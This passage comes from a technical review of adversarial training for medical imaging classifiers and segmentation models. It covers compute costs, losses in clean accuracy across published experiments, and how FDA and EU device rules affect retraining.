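| 300 million | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The networks and training times also differ between rows, so generated images didn't cause the whole improvement. Huang and colleagues kept the network design the same on ImageNet, and 4 million generated images raised robust accuracy by 3 to 5 points. Training the classifier to also imitate the diffusion model's internal values added up to 2 more points.

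Generative models make the shortage of labelled images seem like less of an obstacle, because 50,000 real ones were enough to start from. But a generator needs enough examples of a disease to depict it correctly, so rare diseases could remain a problem.

Collecting more scans for ordinary training would probably not be enough either. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, 2025) tested 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Ten times more data reduced attack success by only 3.2% on average. The attacks were random changes, masks and other distortions. The benefit could be even smaller against PGD, which the study did not use.

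Bartoldson and colleagues also predicted that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%, however much data and computing a developer used. One reason is that some of the allowed alterations change what the picture shows. Three members of the team and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 altered images that the best model had misclassified, and the team judged that 727 were no longer valid examples of their label. In medicine, such wrong labels would add to any mistakes the experts had made.

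### The cost of computing the attacks

Each PGD step runs the network forwards and backwards once, as an ordinary training step does. The usual estimate is therefore that ten PGD steps followed by one training step take about eleven times as much computing as the training step alone.

A more careful count, in units of one forward pass, gives a lower figure. An ordinary training step takes about 3 units, 1 for the forward pass and 2 for the backward pass, which computes gradients for both the network's internal values and its weights. An attack step doesn't change the weights, so its backward pass takes only about 1 unit. Ten attack steps then take 20 units, and the training step brings the total to 23, or 7.7 times as much as ordinary training. Bartoldson and colleagues counted 27 units, or nine times as much, because TRADES also runs the unaltered images through the network.

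| PGD steps | Simple estimate | Plain PGD, careful count | TRADES, careful count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 times | 3 times | 4.3 times |
| 7 | 8 times | 5.7 times | 7 times |
| 10 | 11 times | 7.7 times | 9 times |

Software that computes the weight gradients during the attack and then throws them away will be closer to the simple estimate.

Developers of large models often save time by using fewer steps. *Generalist++* (2025) attributes the limited use of adversarial training on large datasets to the computation it requires, and its ImageNet experiments use three PGD steps instead of ten. The robust ImageNet models in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) also used three steps, though some trained for 300 passes through the dataset. One-step training takes even less computation, but it is prone to "catastrophic overfitting", in which a network suddenly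 loses nearly all its resistance to PGD.

The extra computing time is probably manageable for an ordinary X-ray classifier. If fine-tuning takes 10 hours on one graphics processor (GPU), ten-step adversarial training would take roughly 77 to 110 hours. Trying 20 combinations of settings would take 64 to 92 days of GPU time instead of about 8, which would be inconvenient for a university group but would hardly stop a company.

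Matching the best robust models would take much more computing. Bartoldson and colleagues used over 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train their best CIFAR-10 model, which is about four weeks on one modern GPU at the speed they assume. CIFAR-10 images measure 32 × 32 pixels, and a 224 × 224 image has 49 times as many pixels. Training the same network on the same number of these larger images would then take nearly four years on one GPU, or about three months on 16.

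### CT volumes and pathology slides

The multiplier of about eight to eleven also applies to 3D scans, but ordinary training on them already takes more computation. Developers usually train on blocks cut from a scan, because a whole CT doesn't fit in a GPU's memory. A block of 128 × 128 × 128 voxels has about 42 times as many values as a 224 × 224 image. A small 3D filter also needs 27 multiplications per voxel, compared with 9 per pixel for its 2D equivalent, so a similar layer takes about 125 times as much arithmetic.

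Suppose ordinary training of a 3D segmentation model takes two days on one GPU. Adversarial training with ten PGD steps would take 15 to 22 days. For five cross-validation models, the total would rise from 10 GPU-days to between 77 and 110. Memory is less of a problem because the attack steps run one after another and can reuse the same space.

Robust training can be far harder on whole-slide pathology images. A slide of 100,000 × 100,000 pixels contains about 200,000 tiles of 224 × 224 pixels. If a tenth of them show tissue, the model must process about 20,000 tiles for a slide that may have only one label, such as "cancer".

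Developers often avoid most of this work by running each tile once through a large pretrained network, saving the results and training only a small classifier on them. Adversarial training rules this out because the attack changes the pixels, so the saved results no longer apply. With ten PGD steps, each tile needs 20 passes through the large network for the attack (one forward and one backward per step) and 1 more to process the altered tile. Over 20 rounds of training, that comes to 420 passes per tile instead of 1.

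A developer could attack the saved results directly, which would take little computing. But a limit on changes to those values doesn't correspond to any simple limit on changes to the pixels, so the developer would still have to test separately whether the model resists altered slides. Training on individually labelled tiles, like the lymph-node images above, would take about as much computing as training on ordinary 2D images, but someone would have to label the tiles.

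## What adversarial training does to medical models in controlled experiments

Adversarial training usually makes a medical classifier far more resistant to attacks than the same classifier trained normally, but it typically lowers accuracy on ordinary images by 2 to 13 percentage points. This loss is one of the better-supported reasons for avoiding the method. Scarce data explains less of the loss than the theorems suggest, since some models lost accuracy despite tens of thousands of training images, while one trained on only 8,000 X-rays lost none. Segmentation models have lost very little accuracy, but researchers have tested few of them.

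### Small and large datasets

*Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest of these comparisons. They trained the network ResNet-50 to find ligament injuries in knee MRI (3,081 slices from 917 scans), cancer in lung CT (6,691 patches cut from 888 scans) and several diseases in 191,027 chest X-rays from the public CheXpert collection. For adversarial training they used ten PGD steps and a budget of 0.005, or about 1.3 grey levels.

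Adversarial training lowered the AUC significantly on the MRI and CT images, and by less on the much larger set of X-rays. This fits the explanation that scarce data causes the drop, but the three tasks differ in many ways besides dataset size, so Han and colleagues also trained on random subsets containing 1% (1,910 images) and 10% (19,103 images) of the X-rays.

A shortage of data alone explains this second test less well. For an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and a collapsed lung, the adversarially trained model did about as well with 10% of the labelled X-rays as with all of them. The AUC kept rising with more data only when the researchers also used dual batch normalisation, which changes how the network normalises its internal values.

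Pneumonia was an exception: adversarially trained models were less accurate and less stable than the ordinary one, with or without dual batch normalisation. Han and colleagues suggest that there were too few cases, since only 2.4% of CheXpert is positive for pneumonia. That is still more than 4,000 X-rays, so other causes may have contributed. For pneumonia and all but one of the other diseases, they counted uncertain labels as positive, which probably made some pneumonia labels wrong. They also measured performance on only 202 scans. At a rate of 2.4%, about five of those would show pneumonia, too few for a reliable AUC.

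The small test set also weakens their main claim, that a model with dual batch normalisation is as accurate as an ordinary one. They found no significant difference in AUC, but they required a p-value below 0.001, much stricter than the usual 0.05. If 60 of the 202 scans showed a disease and the true AUC were 0.85, the measured AUC could easily be off by 0.06 in either direction, though comparing two models on the same scans reduces the uncertainty somewhat. They could have missed a real loss of 0.02 or 0.03.

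Their external test, which ran the CheXpert-trained models on 22,433 X-rays from another institution, is more convincing. The model with dual batch normalisation beat the standard adversarially trained one and came close to the ordinary one, though it was slightly worse than the ordinary one at detecting an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and partial lung collapse. Tests like this are rare. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 516 publications in which fewer than 6% of diagnostic imaging applications had any external validation.

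### How dual batch normalisation works

Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which keep the network's internal values in a steady range during training. For each feature, the layer computes

$$\mathrm{BN}(h) = \gamma\,\frac{h-\mu}{s} + \beta$$

Here h is the feature's value for one image, μ and s are its mean and standard deviation over the current batch, and γ and β are learned parameters. After training, the layer uses averages of μ and s saved from the training batches.

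Adversarial changes shift these averages. Suppose a feature has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 on clean scans, and a mean of 14 and a standard deviation of 4 on altered ones. On a clean scan, a value of 12 is one standard deviation above average, but a network that learned its averages from altered scans computes (12 − 14)/4 = −0.5 and treats the value as below average.

Dual batch normalisation gives the network two sets of these layers. One training step goes as follows:

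1. Draw 64 scans and use PGD to make an altered copy of each.
2. Run the clean scans through the network with the first set of normalisation layers, and compute the loss.
3. Run the altered copies through the same filters with the second set, and compute the loss again.
4. Add the two losses and update the network. Both losses change the shared filters, but each set of normalisation parameters responds only to its own images.

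To explain why this recovers accuracy, Han and colleagues approximate the loss on an altered image:

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \delta^{\top}\nabla_x L(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta$$

The first term is the ordinary loss. The other two depend on how steeply the loss rises around the image and how that slope changes (H is the matrix of second derivatives). Adversarial training makes both small, so the model reacts less to small changes of any kind, including faint details that help distinguish sick patients from healthy ones. With two sets of normalisation layers, these two terms still affect the shared filters but not the normalisation parameters for clean images.

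A comparison of the networks' layers showed that, after adversarial training with one set of normalisation layers, the first 35 layers, about 65% of the network, carried roughly the same information, as if the network had become shallower. When clean scans passed through a network with two sets, the pattern was much like that of an ordinarily trained network.

Part of the benefit may simply come from training on clean scans, which should improve a model's performance on them. The dual formula uses both clean and altered images, while the standard formula uses only altered ones.

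A larger problem is that a hospital doesn't know which scans an attacker has altered, so it would have to run all of them through one set of layers or guess which set to use. Hao, Arefan and colleagues (2024) raise the same objection in *Adversarially Robust Feature Learning for Breast Cancer Diagnosis*. *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* concludes that both adversarial training and dual batch normalisation require precise knowledge of the type of attack. Han and colleagues saw the loss around an image change dramatically when they switched a network between the two sets, so much of the robustness probably depends on the set for altered images. A hospital that used the set for clean images on every scan might recover its accuracy mainly by giving up protection.

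### Radiologists' ratings of saliency maps

Adversarial training may be useful even without attackers. A saliency map marks the pixels that most affect a model's loss, which can show a radiologist what the model relied on. Han and colleagues asked six radiologists to rate maps for 100 images from each collection on a scale from 0 (unrelated to the disease) to 5 (clearly and unambiguously pointing to it). The table gives the mean ratings.

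| Images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with dual batch normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.57 | 2.20 | 2.69 |
| Knee MRI | 0.49 | 0.74 | 2.17 |
| Lung CT | 0.47 | 2.32 | 2.50 |

Training with random noise didn't produce the same improvement. In a further comparison on 100 X-rays, one radiologist's ratings averaged 1.14 and 1.35 for maps from models trained with two strengths of noise, and 2.14 for maps from an adversarially trained model.

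The improvement is large, but even the best maps scored between "doubtful" and "definite partial" correlation with the disease. Han and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows yet whether such maps help doctors make better diagnoses.

### How much clean accuracy classifiers lose

Joel, Umrao and colleagues (2021) found large gains in robustness on small datasets in *Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Stability of Deep Learning Models*. They took a pretrained network, VGG16, and trained it to recognise cancer in 2,600 lung nodules on CT, 1,696 breast lesions on mammograms and 4,000 brain lesions on MRI. Half the images in each adversarial training batch were clean and half were adversarial. Against a PGD attack that changed each pixel by at most 0.002, about half a grey level, adversarial training raised accuracy from 27% to 68% for CT, from 28% to 63% for mammograms and from 24% to 87%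 for MRI.

The published tables omit clean accuracy after adversarial training, but other reported figures give a rough limit on the loss. Models are usually at least as accurate on clean images as on images altered by a one-step attack, so comparing the ordinary models' clean accuracy with the adversarially trained models' accuracy under that attack suggests losses of at most about 5 percentage points for CT, 12 for mammograms and 5 for MRI.

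Joel and colleagues also found that the training budget had to be chosen carefully. A very small budget gave little protection, and above a certain size the model stopped learning and did badly on both clean and altered images. A developer who tried only an unsuitable budget could easily conclude that the method fails.

For *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022) trained ResNets with 8, 20, 32 and 50 layers on 5,863 chest X-rays, about 17,800 skin images and 84,495 retinal OCT images, which show the retina in cross-section. Adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of the 50-layer network from 96.9% to 89.9% on X-rays, from 95.2% to 89.6% on skin images and from 95.2% to 88.7% on OCT.

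On unaltered X-rays, the seven-point drop in accuracy means about 1,010 errors in every 10,000 scans instead of 310. The ordinary network misclassified almost every attacked X-ray, while the adversarially trained one classified 61.1% of them correctly. If every error counts equally, adversarial training would reduce total errors only if attackers altered more than about one scan in ten, and judging by incident records, they alter far fewer.

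The OCT results also count against scarce data as the main cause. OCT was the largest of the three datasets, yet the smaller networks lost the most accuracy on it, between 17 and 32 points. Rodriguez and colleagues trained the OCT models against perturbations of up to 10 grey levels, compared with 3 for X-rays and 1 for skin, and the larger perturbations may have mattered more than the number of images. The exact losses are uncertain. For each of the four ResNets, the paper lists the same ordinary accuracy on skin and OCT images, to two decimal places, so one set is probably a copying error.

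### Whether the size of the network matters

Rodriguez and colleagues advise developers who lack the resources for a defence to choose the smallest model that performs well enough. After ordinary training, a plain network with five convolutional layers kept 88.4% accuracy on X-rays under PGD at a budget of 1, while the 50-layer ResNet kept 0.8%. Paschali and colleagues had found the opposite: the small MobileNet lost the most performance under black-box attacks. The five-layer network may also be a poor example of a small model because, despite having few layers, its published design has about 8.5 million weights in its filters.

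No network size is consistently the most robust after adversarial training. On X-rays, the 8-layer ResNet was the most robust, at 82.1% under attack compared with 61.1% for the 50-layer one. On OCT, the 50-layer network did better, at 68.0% compared with 47.3% for the 8-layer one. In a benchmark by Dong and colleagues, the large network Wide-ResNet scored 41.5% on retinal photographs under AutoAttack, compared with 24.2% for the smaller MobileNetV2. Large networks can fit altered images more easily, but whether that helps seems to depend on the task and training settings.

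### When adversarial training fails on mammograms

Hao and colleagues, at the University of Pittsburgh, got much worse results with the standard method. They used two datasets separately: 4,346 mammograms, apparently the same ones Zhou and colleagues used, and 5,202 from a public Chinese collection. They trained VGG16 with perturbations of up to 0.01, or about 2.6 grey levels. The table gives the AUC for each method.

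| Training method | Pittsburgh, clean | Pittsburgh, attacked | Chinese set, clean | Chinese set, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.692 | 0.588 | 0.649 | 0.415 |
| Adversarial, altered images only | 0.617 | 0.569 | 0.455 | 0.437 |
| Adversarial, half clean and half altered | 0.657 | 0.596 | 0.678 | 0.663 |
| Two sets of normalisation layers | 0.541 | 0.547 | 0.547 | 0.555 |

Training on altered images alone lowered performance on clean images without any clear gain in robustness. On the Chinese mammograms, the model did worse than chance even on clean images. Hao and colleagues partly attribute these results to the small datasets. More data might have helped, but on the same mammograms, training on a mix of clean and altered images produced a model that outperformed an ordinarily trained one on both clean and attacked images.

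The Pittsburgh team also trained only the last convolutional layer and the layers after it. Earlier layers kept the weights they had learned on everyday photographs, so adversarial training couldn't correct any fragile features in them. This may partly explain the failure, and perhaps why two sets of normalisation layers did so badly here after working well for Han and colleagues, who trained on only about 2,500 knee slices in their smallest task. With an added training term that rewards features closely related to the diagnosis, the mixed method scored 0.693 on clean Pittsburgh images and 0.678 on attacked ones.

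A high robustness score can also be misleading. Carey's *New AI training strategies stiffen defense against adversarial attacks* describes a related experiment in which the Pittsburgh team trained a model on mammograms altered by GANs. Its AUC was 0.999 on altered images but 0.412 on real ones, which the researchers attributed to "label leakage". The model had probably learned to recognise traces left by the generators. Because the generators insert or remove signs of cancer, these traces can reveal an image's original label.

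### Five versions of the method on the same images

Dong and colleagues compared five versions of adversarial training under the same conditions, with a budget of 8 grey levels. They used 1,200 retinal photographs (960 for training) and 2,750 skin images (2,000 for training). The table shows how accurately a ResNet-18 told two classes apart.

| Training method | Retina, clean | Retina, AutoAttack | Skin, clean | Skin, AutoAttack |
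|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.3% | 0.0% | 64.9% | 1.6% |
| PGD | 58.8% | 42.1% | 61.2% | 34.8% |
| TRADES | 62.1% | 25.4% | 62.3% | 18.9% |
| MART | 55.0% | 49.2% | 61.1% | 32.3% |
| MPAdvT | 59.5% | 42.7% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| HAT | 62.5% | 20.0% | 68.6% | 22.3% |

MPAdvT, a version of adversarial training designed for medical diagnosis, did about as well as plain PGD training. HAT raised clean accuracy on skin images by almost four points but gave less protection against attacks than most of the other methods.

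All robust accuracies at this budget are below 50%. With two classes, a model that ignored the image and always predicted the more common class would do better. The methods look more useful against weaker attacks. At 2 grey levels, the network trained with PGD still classified 55.2% of the retinal photographs correctly under AutoAttack, compared with 3.8% for the normally trained network. MART's accuracy on these photographs also stayed close to 55% at small budgets, which suggests that the network may have been using little of the image.

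On chest X-rays, however, adversarial training did not reduce performance on clean images. With 8,000 training images and a budget of 8, the clean AUC was 0.714, compared with 0.710 after ordinary training. With a budget of 4, it rose to 0.736. Dong and colleagues think that small changes work as useful augmentation because chest X-rays have similar backgrounds and anatomy. Tsipras and colleagues had already found that adversarial training can sometimes improve performance on clean images when there are few training images.

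With PGD, a pass through the training images on one GPU took 3.3 times as long as with ordinary training for retinal photographs, 3.8 times as long for skin images and almost 11 times as long for segmentation. The increase in training time for the retinal and skin classifiers was therefore far below the dozens of times that the same survey mentions as possible.

### Why clean accuracy falls

In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) tested whether medical classifiers rely on patterns that help with diagnosis but reverse under tiny changes to an image. The weak features in the artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues behave the same way.

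The researchers used five collections of small images, including tissue slides, retinal OCT and chest X-rays. They first trained an ordinary classifier. For each training image that it classified correctly, they picked a wrong class at random, used PGD to alter the image until the classifier predicted that class, and relabeled the image with it. The only pattern connecting the images to their new labels was the one the attack had added, so to a radiologist the dataset would look like ordinary scans with random labels.

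A new classifier trained on this dataset still correctly classified 59.2% of unaltered tissue images (guessing would give about 11%) and 81.6% of unaltered X-rays checked for pneumonia (guessing would give 50%). The fragile patterns must therefore contain real information about the disease, at least within one collection of images.

Adversarial training discourages a model from using features that small perturbations can change. Mouton and colleagues limited perturbations to 4 grey levels and searched extensively for good training settings, but accuracy on clean images, averaged equally over the classes, still fell by 2 to 12 points. It dropped from 88.6% to 76.1% on tissue images and from 82.9% to 72.6% on OCT. Under AutoAttack, the adversarially trained models kept an accuracy of 57% to 74%, while the ordinary models fell to essentially zero.

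On images with artificial noise, blur, compression or altered contrast, however, adversarial training raised accuracy from 24.9% to 45.8% for tissue and from 27.7% to 60.9% for OCT, and it helped on every collection except pneumonia. A developer worried about poor image quality could therefore have a reason to use it even without attackers. But the researchers hadn't trained either model with ordinary augmentation for these corruptions, which would probably have narrowed the gap. Artificial corruptions also don't reproduce all the differences between hospitals, and adversarial training brought no such gain in the external test by Han and colleagues.

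These experiments used images of only 32 × 32 pixels. A small lesion may disappear at that size, so the losses could differ at the resolutions hospitals use.

### Segmentation

Adversarial training has worked better for segmentation than for classification. Dong and colleagues trained U-Net to segment skin lesions and lungs, using 2,000 training images for each. Adversarial training reduced the Dice score on clean images only from 0.883 to 0.867 for skin lesions and from 0.988 to 0.981 for lungs. Under PGD attacks that could change each pixel by up to 8 grey levels, it raised the score from 0.140 to 0.694 for skin lesions and from 0.246 to 0.860 for lungs.

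Lungs and most skin lesions are large and have fairly clear edges, so the network may not need fragile details to find them. Outlining a small tumour in a CT scan could be much harder, and these results provide little evidence about it. But they do weaken the idea that 2,000 labelled images are always too few for adversarial training.

Newer segmentation work often tests robustness to poor images instead of attacks. *MedFM-Robust* (2026) tests five ways of fine-tuning two medical versions of the Segment Anything Model, a large pretrained segmentation network, against 19 kinds of noise, blur and other image faults. Updating all the weights gave the best results on clean images and the smallest average drop on faulty ones, 0.025 in overlap with the correct outline. LoRA, which trains only a small number of added weights, had a drop of 0.048. *RobustMedSAM* (2026) presents another adaptation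 of the same model, which had a Dice score 0.518 higher than a version called MedSAM on degraded images when the user marked the target with points. These results don't change the conclusions about adversarial training, because neither test used an attack computed from the model's gradients.

### Other recent experiments

Dong and colleagues adversarially fine-tuned a medical version of CLIP, a vision-language model that matches images with text, and tested it on three collections of chest X-rays that it hadn't been fine-tuned on. With the best of three training methods, the AUC was 0.702, 0.866 and 0.627 on clean images, and 0.541, 0.694 and 0.505 under PGD. An AUC of 0.505 is barely better than chance, though they describe the robustness as generalising effectively. They didn't compare the model with an ordinarily fine-tuned one, so the results don't show how much adversarial training reduced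 clean performance.

In pathology, choosing a vision transformer isn't a dependable substitute for adversarial training. *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* reports that vision transformers were orders of magnitude more robust than convolutional networks without any special training, which would reduce the need for adversarial training if that held for newer models. But *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* reports that subtle changes to an image can make transformer-based pathology models fail catastrophically.

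Martínez-Martínez and colleagues compared seven training methods on 6,432 chest X-rays, 9,173 mammograms and 3,119 frames from lung ultrasound videos. They report that combining adversarial training with ordinary augmentation gave the best robustness while keeping clean accuracy high. They chose training settings that suited the ordinary model and used the same ones for the robust methods. This keeps the comparison simple but may exaggerate the drawbacks of standard adversarial training, since robust models often need different settings.

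Pal and colleagues retrained their chest X-ray classifier on the original scans plus images from their diffusion attack, giving each altered image the label of its original. This differs slightly from standard adversarial training, because the altered images don't change as the model learns. Reusing the labels also risks teaching the model wrong ones, since a clinician had read some of the altered images differently from the originals.

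### Why the results disagree

The table lists the main comparisons. Values before an arrow are for ordinary training, and values after it are for standard adversarial training. Budgets are in grey levels out of 255, assuming a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Han and colleagues reported their AUCs mainly as curves, so their rows describe the results in words. The figures for Rodriguez and colleagues are for the 50-layer network.

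| Study and task | Images | Budget in training / test | Clean result | Result under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, knee MRI | 3,081 | 1.3 / – | AUC significantly lower | – |
| Han and colleagues, lung CT | 6,691 | 1.3 / – | AUC significantly lower | – |
| Han and colleagues, chest X-ray | 191,027 | 1.3 / several | AUC lower, but by less | Much smaller fall |
| Joel and colleagues, lung CT | 2,600 | 0.8 / 0.5 | 75.4% → not tabulated | 26.9% → 67.7% |
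| Joel and colleagues, mammogram | 1,696 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 76.4% → not tabulated | 27.7% → 63.4% |
| Joel and colleagues, brain MRI | 4,000 | 1.0 / 0.5 | 93.6% → not tabulated | 24.3% → 87.2% |
| Rodriguez and colleagues, chest X-ray | 5,863 | 3 / 10 | 96.9% → 89.9% | Under 2% → 61.1% |
| Rodriguez and colleagues, skin | 17,800 | 1 / 1 | 95.2% → 89.6% | Under 2% → 74.9% |
| Rodriguez and colleagues, OCT | 84,495 | 10 / 4 | 95.2% → 88.7% | Under 22% → 68.0% |
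| Hao and colleagues, Pittsburgh mammograms | 4,346 | 2.6 / 0.03 | AUC 0.692 → 0.617 | AUC 0.588 → 0.569 |
| Hao and colleagues, Chinese mammograms | 5,202 | 2.6 / 0.03 | AUC 0.649 → 0.455 | AUC 0.415 → 0.437 |
| Dong and colleagues, retina, two classes | 1,200 | 8 / 8 | 71.3% → 58.8% | 0.0% → 42.1% |
| Dong and colleagues, skin, three classes | 2,750 | 8 / 8 | 60.0% → 52.0% | 0.1% → 20.9% |
| Dong and colleagues, chest X-ray | 10,000 | 4 / 4 | AUC 0.710 → 0.736 | AUC 0.140 → 0.517 |
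| Dong and colleagues, lung outlines | 2,750 | 8 / 8 | Dice 0.988 → 0.981 | Dice 0.246 → 0.860 |
| Mouton and colleagues, tissue | Public collection | 4 / 4 | 88.6% → 76.1% | About 0% → at least 57% |

The rows with more images don't consistently show smaller losses, but they also differ in task, network and budget, so comparing them is a poor test of the effect of data. Only the experiment with subsets of CheXpert varied the number of images and kept the task the same. In that experiment, adding data beyond the first 10% helped the standard method very little.

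Much of the disagreement about robustness comes from the test budgets, which range from 0.03 to 10 grey levels. Hao and colleagues attacked with a budget a hundred times smaller than the one they trained with because they wanted changes that nobody could see. Saving an image with 256 levels of brightness would normally erase a change of 0.03 grey levels. Their robust AUCs therefore measure resistance to an extremely weak attack, and a model that did well might still fail against a change of one grey level.

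The attacks also differ in strength at the same budget. Dong and colleagues used AutoAttack for classification, as did Mouton and colleagues. Joel and colleagues used PGD and two similar methods, and acknowledged that other kinds of attack might be harder to resist. Rodriguez and colleagues aimed PGD at the class with the lowest predicted probability. With two classes this makes little difference, but with the four OCT classes, causing that specific mistake is usually harder than causing any mistake, so the robust accuracy on OCT may be too high.

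Changing the method of adversarial training can reverse a result, as it did with the mammograms. Joel and colleagues cite an earlier study by Hirano and colleagues in which adversarial training generally didn't make classifiers of skin, OCT and X-ray images more robust. They attribute the conflict with their own results to differences in training, such as using one attack step or several.

Later reviews can make the evidence look broader than it is. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* concludes that adversarial training rarely restores a model's original performance and often reduces accuracy. That is a fair summary, but the review's figures for vulnerability to adversarial attacks match those of Joel and colleagues, so the review shouldn't count as a separate experiment.

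Small test sets add random error. Dong and colleagues tested on 240 retinal photographs, so a measured accuracy of 58.8% is uncertain by about 6 percentage points either way. Rodriguez and colleagues attacked about 150 images per class. Differences of two or three points between defences in these studies may be due to chance, but the rise in accuracy under attack from near zero to 40% or more clearly isn't.

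All of these experiments used stored images, and no prospective clinical trial appears to have tested an adversarially trained imaging model. Such a trial could show whether radiologists catch the additional errors the model makes on ordinary scans, and whether clearer saliency maps help them do so. Without one, developers can measure the loss of accuracy on a test set but not the clinical benefit.

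## Whether regulation discourages robust training, from laws and guidance

Regulation probably gives companies a modest reason to avoid adversarial training, but it can't be the main reason the method is rare, because researchers who never deal with a regulator seldom use it either. The rules make it burdensome to change the model in many products already on sale, but not in new ones. The evidence FDA asks for on clinical performance mostly doesn't cover robustness, although the agency has suggested adversarial training by name in a draft guidance on AI devices.

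### Retraining a product that is already on sale

A US company with a 510(k) clearance needs a new one before it sells a version with a major change in intended use or a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". Both rules come from a binding federal regulation, and FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) explains how the agency interprets them. Improvements count too, so a company can't avoid a submission by showing that the new version is better.

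The guidance takes companies through a series of questions. Suppose that a company sells software that finds pneumonia on chest X-rays with a sensitivity of 92%, and that retraining it with PGD lowers the sensitivity to 89%. The answers would be roughly as follows:

1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the device? No. Security was the purpose, but the retrained model gives some patients a different result.
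2. Does it only return the device to the specification that FDA cleared? No.
3. Does it create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared device doesn't already control? Possibly. Missed pneumonia was always a risk, but it is now more common. The answer may depend on whether a radiologist reads every scan.
4. Does it add or alter a safeguard that is necessary to prevent serious harm? Yes, if the company believes that attacks could seriously harm patients.
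5. Could it significantly affect clinical performance? Probably. The new version misses 30 more patients out of every 1,000 with pneumonia.

A "yes" to any of the last three questions means that the company probably has to submit a new 510(k).

Under the fourth question, FDA considers a new submission likely when a safeguard is necessary to prevent serious harm, but unlikely when it only adds to one that already works. A company with a stronger case that its model needs adversarial training is therefore more likely to need a new clearance.

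Security measures outside the model are easier to add. FDA's examples of changes that need no submission include installing a security patch, and encrypting a configuration file while adding passcodes for remote users. The company only has to document such changes and keep the analysis on file. This gives companies a regulatory reason to choose encryption over adversarial training for a cleared product.

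If retraining doesn't lower accuracy, as in the chest X-ray experiment by Dong and colleagues, it is less clear whether the company needs a new 510(k). FDA warns that even a complete rewrite of a core algorithm with the same performance claims may need one, because it could affect performance indirectly. Adversarial retraining doesn't change the product's code, but it does change the weights that produce the diagnosis. If the company's initial risk assessment finds that a change could have a significant effect, the company has to submit a new 510(k) even when the tests go as planned. FDA encourages companies to discuss unclear cases with the division that cleared the device.

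The main burdens of a new clearance are work and delay. The company has to prepare the evidence before the review, which took a median of 162 days for AI devices authorised in 2024. It can normally keep selling the old version until the new one is cleared.

None of this applies to a company that uses adversarial training before its first submission, since it has to submit anyway. Hundreds of new AI devices a year give companies many opportunities to start with a robust model. A company retraining a product on new scans could also add adversarial training and cover both changes in one submission. If the difficulty of changing a model were the main obstacle, adversarial training should be more common in new products than in updated ones. The public device summaries contain too little detail about training to check this.

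### Planning the change in advance

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets a company get FDA's agreement to future updates when it submits the device. FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers 510(k) clearance, De Novo classification (for new kinds of low- and moderate-risk devices) and premarket approval (for the riskiest devices). Once FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make the changes described in the plan without a new submission for each one.

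A plan has three parts. The previous edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), describes them in more detail. The right-hand column shows what a company might write if it wanted to retrain a pneumonia classifier for robustness. The numbers are illustrative.

| Part | What it covers | Possible content for adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
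| Description of Modifications | The specific changes planned | Retrain the same network with ten PGD steps and a budget of up to 2 grey levels, for the same intended use |
| Modification Protocol | How the company will develop, validate and introduce them | Test on scans from hospitals that supplied no training data; release only if sensitivity falls by no more than one percentage point and robust accuracy under AutoAttack reaches 60% |
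| Impact Assessment | Benefits, risks and how the company will reduce the risks | Weigh any additional missed cases against resistance to altered scans |

Retraining for robustness could probably fit such a plan, because retraining practices are one of the protocol's four components, along with data management, performance evaluation and update procedures. FDA's example scenarios include software for skin lesions and software that checks the position of feeding tubes on X-rays, so the agency clearly expects plans for imaging models. The company would have to be precise, though, because FDA recommends only a "limited number" of specifically described modifications (FDA Law Blog, 2025). A promise to "improve robustness" with no stated method, budget or test would probably be too vague.

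Adversarial training can still reduce accuracy even when a plan removes the need for an additional submission. In the experiments on medical classifiers, it typically lowered clean accuracy by 2 to 13 percentage points. Under the illustrative plan above, a model that lost that much sensitivity would fail the release test, and the company would have to keep the old version or go back to FDA. The company could write a looser limit into the plan, but would then have to persuade FDA that patients were better off with a less sensitive model.

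Companies also have to consider a PCCP early, because FDA reviews it as part of a marketing submission. A company whose product has no plan needs a submission to add one. Only 16.7% of the summaries of AI devices authorised in 2024 mentioned a PCCP. Even an authorised plan doesn't cover every change. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the final guidance explains when a modification still requires a new submission. Devices with premarket approval must also remain safe and effective after the change, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

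### Changes under European rules

Most diagnostic software sold in the European Union needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses medical devices. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, a company has to tell its notified body before making substantial changes to its quality management system or to the range of devices covered. For the riskiest devices, the notified body also has to approve any change that could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use. This resembles the US rule, so retraining a model can involve extra work in Europe too.

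The regulation is stricter about products certified under the older EU directives. Companies can keep selling these products until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the type of device, but only if they don't significantly change the design or intended purpose. If retraining changed a product's diagnostic performance, the company might need a full certificate under the new regulation before selling the retrained version. This could deter retraining more than having to file a new 510(k) would, but the rule is temporary and doesn't affect new models.

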